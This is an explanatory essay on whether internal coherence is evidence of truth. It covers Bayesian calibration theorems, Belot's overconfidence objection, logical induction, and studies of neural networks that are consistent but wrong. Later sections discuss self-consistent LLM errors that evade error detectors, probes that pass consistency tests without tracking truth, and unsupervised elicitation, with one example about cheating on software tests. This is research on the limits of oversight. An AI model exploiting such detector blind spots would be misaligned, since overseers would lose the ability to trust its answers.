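Many beliefs come in degrees. For example, an agent might be 70% confident that a search will stop. Philosophers call these degrees of belief, or credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. They are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A Bayesian agent starts with coherent degrees of belief, called its prior. When it learns something, it adopts the probabilities conditional on what it has learned.

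Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about bets. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. It will think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Coherent degrees of belief never make an agent accept a finite set of bets that is certain to lose.

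Coherence, like consistency, rules out beliefs that conflict with one another but does not require them to fit the world. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, though Kadane would not expect the person to keep these beliefs for many days.

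Soundness is harder to match, because a single outcome does not make a forecast of 30% true or false. Over many forecasts, we can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But calibration is a weaker property than soundness. A forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated but tells us nothing specific about tomorrow. Calibration also does not imply coherence, whereas soundness implies consistency. In the following four-day cycle, repeated forever, half of the events given 50% happen, all of those given 100% happen and none of those given 0% do, but the two probabilities never add up to 100%.

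| Day | Weather | Probability of rain | Probability of no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Dry | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | Rain | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | Dry | 0% | 50% |

The parallel also fails because a Bayesian agent can use observations to correct a mistaken prior, within limits that depend on what the prior allows for, whereas the waiting agent's theory W yields only consequences of its axioms.

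### A forecaster certain of becoming calibrated

Dawid considers a weather forecaster who gives probabilities for the next day's events and learns the results before making the next forecast. Suppose that each day, whatever has happened so far, the forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver has a 50% probability of exceeding. By his own probabilities, these events therefore behave like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds his figure on 80 of the first 100 days, he gave that outcome a probability of less than one in a billion, but if he is coherent, he has to treat it as a coincidence. He may raise his figure for day 101, but he must still give a 50% probability to the maximum exceeding the new one.

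Dawid's theorem is much more general. It applies to any test set of days, such as the days when the forecast probability of rain is close to 30%, or the days that follow a wet day, as long as the decision to include a day depends only on what the forecaster knows the day before. The theorem compares the average forecast for those days with the proportion on which it rained. A coherent forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set never runs out, the difference between the two tends to zero.

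We can think of the proof as a series of bets. On each day in the test set, a gambler bets on rain at the forecaster's odds, staking $1, then $1/2, $1/3, $1/4 and so on. The forecaster thinks every bet is fair. Because the stakes shrink quickly enough, the variance of the gambler's total winnings never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41, and a theorem about fair games implies that the total settles to a finite amount with probability 1. But if it rained 10 percentage points more often than forecast in the long run, the winnings would grow without limit, roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...). So the forecaster gives a lasting discrepancy of this kind a probability of zero.

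This argument uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, not the actual weather. Kadane's forecaster who believes odd-numbered days are wet is therefore exactly as certain of being calibrated as a good meteorologist. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed such theorems in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* and found that coherent forecasters always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they expect it only under further conditions.

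Dawid found the result disturbing. A coherent forecaster with feedback has already taken his track record into account in arriving at a forecast of 30%. It would therefore be incoherent for him to revise it to 20% because events he gave a 30% chance have happened 20% of the time, even though that revision seems sensible. The theorem also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, a principle named by Dennis Lindley. Dawid reads the rule as a ban on giving probability zero to anything that one cannot reasonably ignore. Coherence requires the forecaster to give probability zero to being miscalibrated, but miscalibration is too common in practice for him to reasonably ignore.

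Kadane was less troubled, because a complete prior would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, which he pointed out no person could do. Someone who had such a prior could reasonably expect to learn, in the infinitely distant future, everything there is to know about tomorrow's rain. Kadane's reply makes the certainty understandable, but the certainty is still not evidence of accuracy, because the odd-and-even believer can give the same justification.

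Dawid considered one possible solution, a coherent prior that would stay calibrated whatever happened, but doubted that any existed. Oakes (1985) proved him right in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Any given forecaster would be miscalibrated if it rained on every day they gave rain a probability below 50% and on no other days.

### Belot's charge of overconfidence

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) used this kind of certainty to object to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. In his examples, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Suppose it has to judge the claim that the sequence is all 0s from some point on. This claim has the same form as the Σ2 sentence "after some step, the program prints nothing more", and no finite number of digits settles it.

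Suppose the agent gives 50% probability to the digits coming from a fair coin and spreads the other 50% over all the sequences that end in 0s, giving each a nonzero probability. By a standard theorem, the agent is certain that its credence in "all 0s from some point on" will tend to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

A sequence that defeats this agent is easy to construct. It starts with 0s until the agent's credence rises above one half. It then continues with digits that rule out the most likely remaining sequences ending in 0s, until the credence falls below one half. These two steps repeat forever, so the agent never settles on an answer. Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. He calls a prior open-minded if no finite amount of data can permanently fix its answer, and he shows that open-minded priors fail on sequences that are "typical" in the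 topological sense.

A game illustrates this sense of "typical". Two players build a sequence by taking turns to add as many digits as they like. One wants the agent to judge the sequence correctly in the long run, and the other wants it to fail. The second player can always win by adding, on each turn, digits that push the agent's credence above one half and then below it. Belot uses the same game to show that every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences.

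The agent must nevertheless give a total probability of zero to all the sequences that defeat it. It is as confident of succeeding at this problem as at estimating the bias of a coin, where success really is almost guaranteed. Belot concludes that Bayesianism is at fault for "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty".

### Replies to Belot

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) reject the topological standard in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. They show that the conditions they take to underlie Belot's criticism would themselves require extreme opinions. For example, an agent that believes a coin is fair is certain that the proportion of heads will tend to one half. But the sequences with that property are topologically negligible, so a rule against being certain of negligible sets would forbid believing that any coin is fair.

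In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot needs only the weaker premise that it is sometimes permissible to doubt one's own convergence. They compare this to de Finetti's infinite lottery, which has one ticket for each whole number. It seems permissible to think this lottery fair. But the usual axiom of countable additivity requires the tickets' separate probabilities to add up to the probability that some ticket wins, which is 1. If each ticket has probability zero, the sum is zero, and if each has the same positive probability, the sum is infinite.

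De Finetti accepted only finite additivity, which requires probabilities to add up for finitely many events at a time. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Bayesians who follow de Finetti can doubt their own convergence. Nielsen and Stewart go further and construct, for any ordinary prior, a finitely additive prior that agrees with it on every event settled by finitely many digits. This new prior also gives positive probability to every topologically typical set on which it would fail.

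This answers the charge that coherence alone forces certainty, but it does little to improve accuracy. The two priors give the same probabilities for any finite stretch of digits, so the modest agent is no better calibrated than the certain one. Gong, Kadane and colleagues object in *Deceptive Credences* (2020) that the modest priors also allow an agent to become certain of falsehoods. It is also unclear which guarantees of learning hold without countable additivity. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe refuted a theorem of Nielsen's (2021) on this question in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026).

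Other replies keep countable additivity and examine where convergence fails. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, shows that for several classes of simpler questions, convergence is topologically typical as well as certain by the agent's own probabilities. Every sufficiently complex class, however, includes some questions with the feature that worried Belot. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) addresses the suspicion that agents arbitrarily dismiss the sequences on which they fail. For certain computable problems, an agent succeeds on exactly those sequences that are algorithmically random relative to its prior, which means roughly that they pass every test in a certain class of statistical tests based on that prior. The division between success and failure is therefore principled, but it still depends on the prior.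 If an agent is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the coin is actually fair, the record of its tosses will almost certainly fail such tests.

Belot's objection does not really need topology. The convergence theorem shows that a coherent agent cannot consistently be a sceptic about its own learning, whether its prior is good or bad. As Zaffora Blando notes, the theorem gives no external guarantee that the agent will reach the truth.

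### Opposite verdicts that do not depend on being right

A consistent theory that includes PA cannot prove its own soundness, whether or not it is sound. PA and W both fail to prove even their own consistency, although only PA is sound. By contrast, a coherent forecaster with feedback and a countably additive prior must be certain that it will be calibrated, whether or not it will be. The good meteorologist and the odd-and-even believer are both certain of this, although only the meteorologist is right.

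The two results are compatible because they concern different idealisations. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what an agent can derive in finitely many steps from axioms that a program can list. Dawid's forecaster instead starts with a probability for every event, with all the logical consequences already worked out. We measure the probability of his success by his own prior, which assigns probability zero to the set of futures in which he fails.

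### A coin whose true bias is missing from the prior

Dawid notes that, under weak conditions, a coherent forecaster becomes calibrated if its prior covers the process that produces the data. Otherwise, calibration is not guaranteed.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads come up 60% of the time or 70% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. It then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. The observed sequence has a probability of 0.6⁵⁰ × 0.4⁵⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰ under the second. The ratio is (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰, so the odds favour 60% by about 794 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, they favour it by about 10²⁹ to 1. The agent has made no mistake in its calculations, and 60% is closer to the truth than 70%. But the calculations only compare the two hypotheses, so no sequence of tosses can lower the agent's confidence in both.

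A simple test of fit can detect the error. If heads come up 60% of the time, we expect 60 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The agent saw 50, which is about 2 standard deviations too few. A result at least this low would happen about 3% of the time, which is suspicious but not decisive. In 1,000 tosses we expect 600 heads with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so 500 heads is about 6.5 standard deviations too few. A count at least that low has a probability of about one in ten billion. The 70% hypothesis fits worse in both cases.

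This test is an external check, because the agent's reasoning did not produce the count of heads. Updating on the tosses also uses that count, but only to divide a total probability of 100% between the two hypotheses. The test compares each hypothesis with the coin, so both can fail.

When none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its probabilities can also swing back and forth forever. *Embedded World-Models*, a survey of such problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions this possibility. Suppose the agent's two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, and the coin is again fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads lead by 12, the agent is more than 99% sure of 60%, and whenever tails lead by 12, it is more than 99% sure of 40%. With a fair coin, both will almost certainly keep happening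 forever.

The agent is still guaranteed never to predict much worse than the best hypothesis on its list. For example, if it gives a hypothesis a prior probability of one half, the probability it gives to any sequence of data is at least half of what that hypothesis gives. As MIRI points out, this bound on predictive loss does not ensure calibration or good estimates of underlying quantities such as the coin's bias.

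### Whether the test belongs inside Bayesian reasoning

A strict Bayesian will say that the agent's prior was too narrow. If it had given a 1% probability to the coin being fair, that probability would have risen to about 13% after the first 100 tosses and to almost 100% after 1,000. Better still, it could have started with a uniform prior over every bias from 0 to 1. Its probability of heads on the next toss would then be (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r heads in n tosses, which is exactly one half after 50 heads in 100.

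But this broader prior still treats the tosses as independent given the bias, so if heads and tails strictly alternate, the agent's forecasts stay close to 50% forever. They look calibrated overall, but Dawid suggests selecting only the tosses that follow a head. All of these are tails, so the model's forecasts for them are badly wrong. One could extend the prior again to cover dependence between tosses, but some other pattern would cause the same problem.

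A hypothesis that means "something I have not thought of" is difficult to use, as MIRI's explanation of Bayesian testing shows. To update on an observation, the agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes it, and "something else" gives no definite probability to 50 heads.

Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, using them while they work and modifying or discarding them when they clearly conflict with the results. George Box proposed a similar view in 1980, in which scientists build a series of Bayesian models, test each against the data, and replace those that fail. Dawid admitted that revising probabilities this way is incoherent and is not guaranteed to do better than a coherent procedure. Kadane objected that a complete prior already determines the response to every possible observation, so the forecaster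 has no reason to change anything. Kadane also argued that no finite run of results contradicts a claim about the infinite limit.

Kadane's objection is correct for an agent whose prior covers every possibility. Actual agents' priors leave some out, so Dawid's procedure seems unavoidable for them. An agent that refuses to test its list of hypotheses as a whole will grow more and more confident in the 60% coin as it sees more tosses.

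### Logical induction

The agents discussed so far have been uncertain about the world but not about logic. A real agent also has to guess at mathematical facts it has not yet proved, including what programs will do. MIRI explains that ordinary Bayesian methods fail here because no program can compute coherent probabilities that respect all the consequences of a theory like PA. If an agent instead starts with simpler probabilities and updates on each new proof, its probabilities may oscillate wildly.

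Scott Garrabrant and co-authors proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016), based on an imaginary market. Each sentence of arithmetic has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, an algorithm sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in various sentences, and these prices are its degrees of belief. Another program lists more and more theorems of PA. The traders are all the programs that can work out their trades quickly, in a precise sense. We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that the theorems listed so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and co-authors constructed one, though it is far too slow to use.

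A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent limits. If the limiting prices of "this program halts" and "this program never halts" added up to 90 cents, a trader could keep buying one share of each for about 90 cents, and its profits would grow without limit because the pair must be worth $1. Similar trades would profit from any other violation of the laws of probability, and they also push the price of each theorem towards $1.

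But the limits need not match the truth. For example, ¬Con(PA) is false, but PA never refutes it. If its price tended to zero, a trader could buy one share when the price first fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would own more and more shares. PA never rules out that each share is worth $1, so the trader's possible gains would be unbounded, and it would exploit the market. The price must therefore stay above some positive amount forever. By the same argument, the price of any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes stays strictly between $0 and $1.

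This caution is reasonable, since nothing within PA distinguishes false undecided sentences from true ones. A logical inductor never becomes certain of Con(PA), but it is less wrong than the waiting agent, which is certain of ¬Con(PA). It does better on claims about proofs of limited length. On day n, it assigns a probability to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than n symbols, and this probability tends to 1 as n grows. The same is true if the length limit is 2ⁿ, or any other computable function of n, however fast it grows.

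### Gaifman's condition

A logical inductor's limiting beliefs about PA resemble W's. For each number, they assign probability 1 to the claim that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but they also assign positive probability to the claim that some number does. Haim Gaifman's condition, from the 1960s, rules this out. It requires the probability that every number has a property P to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have P. Here the limit is 1, so under this condition Con(PA) must have probability 1.

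Gaifman's condition is the probabilistic counterpart of ω-consistency. An agent that is certain of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but also certain that some number lacks P, violates the condition in the most extreme way. So does the agent in de Finetti's fair lottery, who is certain that some ticket will win and, for each ticket, certain that it will lose. Gaifman's condition is countable additivity applied to statements about numbers, so the modest agents that Elga defends have given up a requirement of the same kind.

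Gaifman's condition guarantees much more truth than ω-consistency does. An ω-consistent theory can still have a false axiom, such as Kreisel's κ. But if an agent has coherent probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition, and it gives probability 1 to the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, then it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof is essentially the induction on rank which shows that ω-consistent beliefs are all true if they settle every sentence. Gaifman's condition covers the step to "every number has P".

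No agent that runs on a computer can meet this standard. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences. A formula can describe any probabilities that a program computes, and also any that it only approaches in the limit, as a logical inductor does. So such probabilities cannot match the truth for every sentence, and they must violate Gaifman's condition somewhere if they are coherent and respect the axioms. (Coherence has no such problem, as the logical inductor shows.)

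### When agreement is evidence of truth

Coherentism is the view in epistemology that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together rather than by resting on a foundation. Its critics have long raised the isolation objection, that beliefs can fit together perfectly and have no connection to the world. The events in a carefully plotted novel fit together, as do the theorems of W.

Coherentists often reply that extensive agreement would be an unlikely coincidence if the beliefs were false. That is sometimes true, as when independent witnesses agree. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and two witnesses each judge such claims correctly 80% of the time. If they are independent, the probability that both say the claim is true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false. Their agreement therefore raises the claim's probability to 0.64/0.68, or about 94%.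 If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability is 80%, the same as with one witness.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how likely copying is. If there is a 50% chance that the second witness copied the first, agreement raises the probability to about 86%. The number of possible answers matters too. Suppose the witnesses have to identify one of ten equally likely suspects, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. Two independent witnesses who name the same person are then right about 99% of the time, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same innocent suspect. But agreement raises the probability only if the witnesses are already more reliable than chance, so two witnesses who are guessing are no more likely to be right when they agree.

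An agent that checks its conclusions by repeating the same reasoning gains no independent evidence, just as a second witness who only repeats the first one's account adds none. Repeated sampling from one language model raises a similar problem, because the samples can share the same errors. Agreement between two theories also doesn't test an axiom they share. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) and a theory with fewer induction axioms but the same false assumption, ¬Con(PA), both prove the false statement that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually stops.

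A more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They considered independent, equally reliable witnesses who each report one claim, and held fixed the prior probability that all the claims are true. Let x be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that the witness reports it if it is true. More reliable witnesses have a smaller x. Each false claim in a possible combination of true and false claims multiplies the weight of that combination by x. The following example has two sets of three claims.

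| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three are true | 10% | 10% |
| Prior probability that exactly one is false | 30% | 10% |
| Prior probability that exactly two are false | 0% | 80% |
| Prior probability that all three are false | 60% | 0% |
| Probability that all are true after good witnesses report them (x = 0.1) | 77% | 85% |
| Probability that all are true after weaker witnesses report them (x = 0.5) | 31% | 29% |

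Set B is more likely to be true when the witnesses are good, but set A is more likely when they are weaker. If a measure of coherence depended only on the probabilities of the claims and ranked one set above the other, the higher-ranked set would be the less probable one for some witnesses. So no such measure can rank all sets of claims so that more coherence always means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal.

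Erik Olsson proved a related result in *Against Coherence* (2005). In his simplest case, two independent witnesses make the same report, and each is either fully reliable or completely uninformative, but nobody knows which. Even under these favourable conditions, more coherent reports are not always more likely to be true, whichever informative measure of coherence is used. An agent that finds its beliefs in agreement therefore still has to check where they came from and whether those sources are reliable and independent, because it cannot learn this from the agreement alone.

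## Learned models that agree with themselves and are wrong

Unlike the agents in earlier sections, which had exact axioms or exact probabilities, a trained neural network has neither. It is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit the data. A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Its answers need not follow logic. It may output A and "if A then B" but also "not B", and most models give contradictory answers if asked enough questions. In a theory, one contradiction would make every sentence provable, but a network that gives contradictory answers about the rainfall in Boston can still be right about arithmetic.

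Gödel's and Löb's theorems therefore do not apply directly to a network's answers. Nor does the guarantee that a consistent theory proves no false never-claim, which requires a theory that can reproduce every finite computation as a proof. But a model's agreement with itself still does not measure whether its answers are true. A model can be accurate without being consistent, or give the same wrong answer every time. It can also be accurate and coherent on the kind of data it learned from, and wrong on other data.

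### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that learns from driving directions also learns the map. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next direction. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third on 91 million random walks.

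All three models did well on the usual tests. The direction they rated most likely was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But a test of legal moves is weak when most moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

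Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a test of coherence. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with the right map should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect model scores 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained with altered street lengths 0.05, and the random-walk model 0.50. When they drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

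The incoherence made the shortest-route model bad at handling detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of its turns, it completed only about two thirds of its trips without an illegal move, and at 50% it completed none. The random-walk model handled detours much better, completing 74% of its trips when they replaced three quarters of its turns. In a similar test, the language model GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in the set but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

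For the random-walk model, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) corrects Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that their transformers were very far from recovering the street map. The researchers found that the activity inside the network encodes the taxi's current position. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the position from this activity at least 90% of the time. They also altered the activity to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next direction was then the right one for the new position. This never happened without the alteration, and it happened in 8% of cases when the alteration encoded a random intersection.

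The random-walk model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. The patterns of activity for different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. This happens mostly on long trips. The origins and destinations in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the coherence score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The model had located both routes at the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected from the coherence test, including the 94 pairs that failed.

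The original diagnosis is better supported for the other two models, in which the same method could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. The shortest-route model therefore clearly gives accurate answers without a coherent picture behind them. For the random-walk model, the failed coherence test correctly showed that something was wrong, but researchers had to look inside the network to find out what it was.

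### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar experiment with physics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. All the orbits followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

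To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. They reasoned that a model that already represents orbits in Newton's terms should learn this easily, but the predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's answers. Repeating the search on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for every sample, so the test could detect the law.

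In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the experiment presented the data. The 2025 team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so the model would learn to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

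When given the last 2 positions, the model encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly in its internal activity (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When given the last 100, it encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, before Newton explained them by a force. The model with 100 positions works more like Kepler, fitting a curve to past positions and extending it. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they give the planet's approximate velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes.

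The ellipse-fitting model also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two models by accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore choose the one that had not found the law. That model's predictions are coherent and correct for one planet and one sun. If a second star pulled on the planet, the path would no longer be an ellipse, although Newton's law would still hold. Liu and colleagues suggest that only the force-based model could handle conditions unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation. Their evidence is also limited because, as Vafa and colleagues point out about all methods of this kind, being able to read a quantity from a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it.

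### Wrong answers that never vary

A common way to check a language model is to ask it the same question several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so an answer it is unsure of tends to change. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors this check misses. They took the model's most likely answer to each question and drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

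They counted these errors on one set of science questions and one set of trivia questions, for nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary from one answer to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger share of the larger models' errors therefore cannot be found by repeating the question. The models are from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families of 2024, so the trend may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

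Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. The table gives results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
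| Probability the model gives to its own wording | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The first result follows almost from the definition. Self-consistent errors show no spread of meanings, while some correct answers do, so the detector rates the errors as slightly safer than correct answers. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those methods don't measure variation. Even the classifier trained on labelled right and wrong answers was worse at distinguishing these errors from correct answers.

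The definition also includes some answers that the model gives often but not always. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time, there is about a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that all 15 extra answers will repeat it. More samples would expose some of these errors, but not those that the model makes every time.

A second model helps catch self-consistent errors because different models tend to make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Answers from the two models are closer to independent evidence than 16 answers from one model are, though a model and its overseer can still share errors.

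### Features that satisfy a consistency test

*Discovering Latent Knowledge* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method meant to use consistency to find out what a model treats as true, without using any correct answers. The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two copies, one with "Yes" added and one with "No". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the network's internal activity for each copy and gives a probability that the answer is correct. Training pushes the two probabilities, p for "Yes" and q for "No", to add up to 1, and pushes the smaller one towards 0 so that the probe doesn't give 50% for everything. It does this by minimising (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

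Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions meets these conditions perfectly, contrary to the hope that few features of a network's activity other than truth would. Take the feature "this question has an even number of letters". Let the probe answer p = 1 and q = 0 when the number is even, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero. The probe's answers to each question and its negation are perfectly coherent, but they depend only on the number of letters, not on what is true.

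The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews that a probe should sort into positive and negative, adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods did no better than chance at sorting the reviews. The other two methods sorted them by the random word instead, as did contrast-consistent search in many of its 50 runs, some with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods learned to predict her opinion instead of the tone of the review. The experiments show that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent, and that a feature can meet the consistency conditions without being the truth. They don't show how often training on ordinary data would go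 wrong, because the researchers planted these features themselves.

### Training a model on its own coherence

A more ambitious use of coherence is to train a model on answers it has labelled itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called internal coherence maximisation. It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict a large body of text but has not been trained further as an assistant. The method then searches for the highest-scoring way to label a set of unlabelled claims "true" or "false". The score is the labels' mutual predictability (how confidently the model can predict each label given all the others) minus a penalty for each logical conflict, such as two different answers to one sum both marked "true".

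One of the paper's examples shows why both parts matter. It has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that the two claims in each opposed pair get different labels. "False, true, false, true" meets this requirement, and so does the reverse. The first assignment scores higher because it fits what the pretrained model has learned about harmlessness.

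Trying every assignment of labels would take too long, so the program starts with a small number of random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any logical conflict this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it undo poor early choices. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the resulting labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model trained on labels from outside.

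| Task | Own labels | Outside labels | Source of the outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | Correct answers |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | Correct answers |
| Judging which reply is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.5% | Human annotators |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | Correct answers |

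On the last task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

The labels are accurate because the pretrained model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it accurate. They are therefore not a real counterexample to the claim that coherence is no guide to truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of behaviours, and shows that maximising it keeps the trained model close to what pretraining has already made probable. The search for labels uses no outside answers, but the paper classes the full pipeline, including pretraining, as only partly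 unsupervised. Agreement among the labels is useful here for the same reason as agreement among witnesses who are each right more often than chance.

The method fails when pretraining has not supplied the relevant concept. Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. Labels can also be consistent with each other and contain no information. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical penalty from the task of comparing replies, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, so each label was perfectly predictable from the others.

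Mutual predictability was meant to answer Farquhar's objection, because an arbitrary feature such as the number of letters would be hard for the model to predict. But features other than truth can also be easy to predict. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on data with prominent features other than truth. They did not test internal coherence maximisation, but they included a related method that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy. In that method, the model labels examples repeatedly, using its previous labels as a guide.

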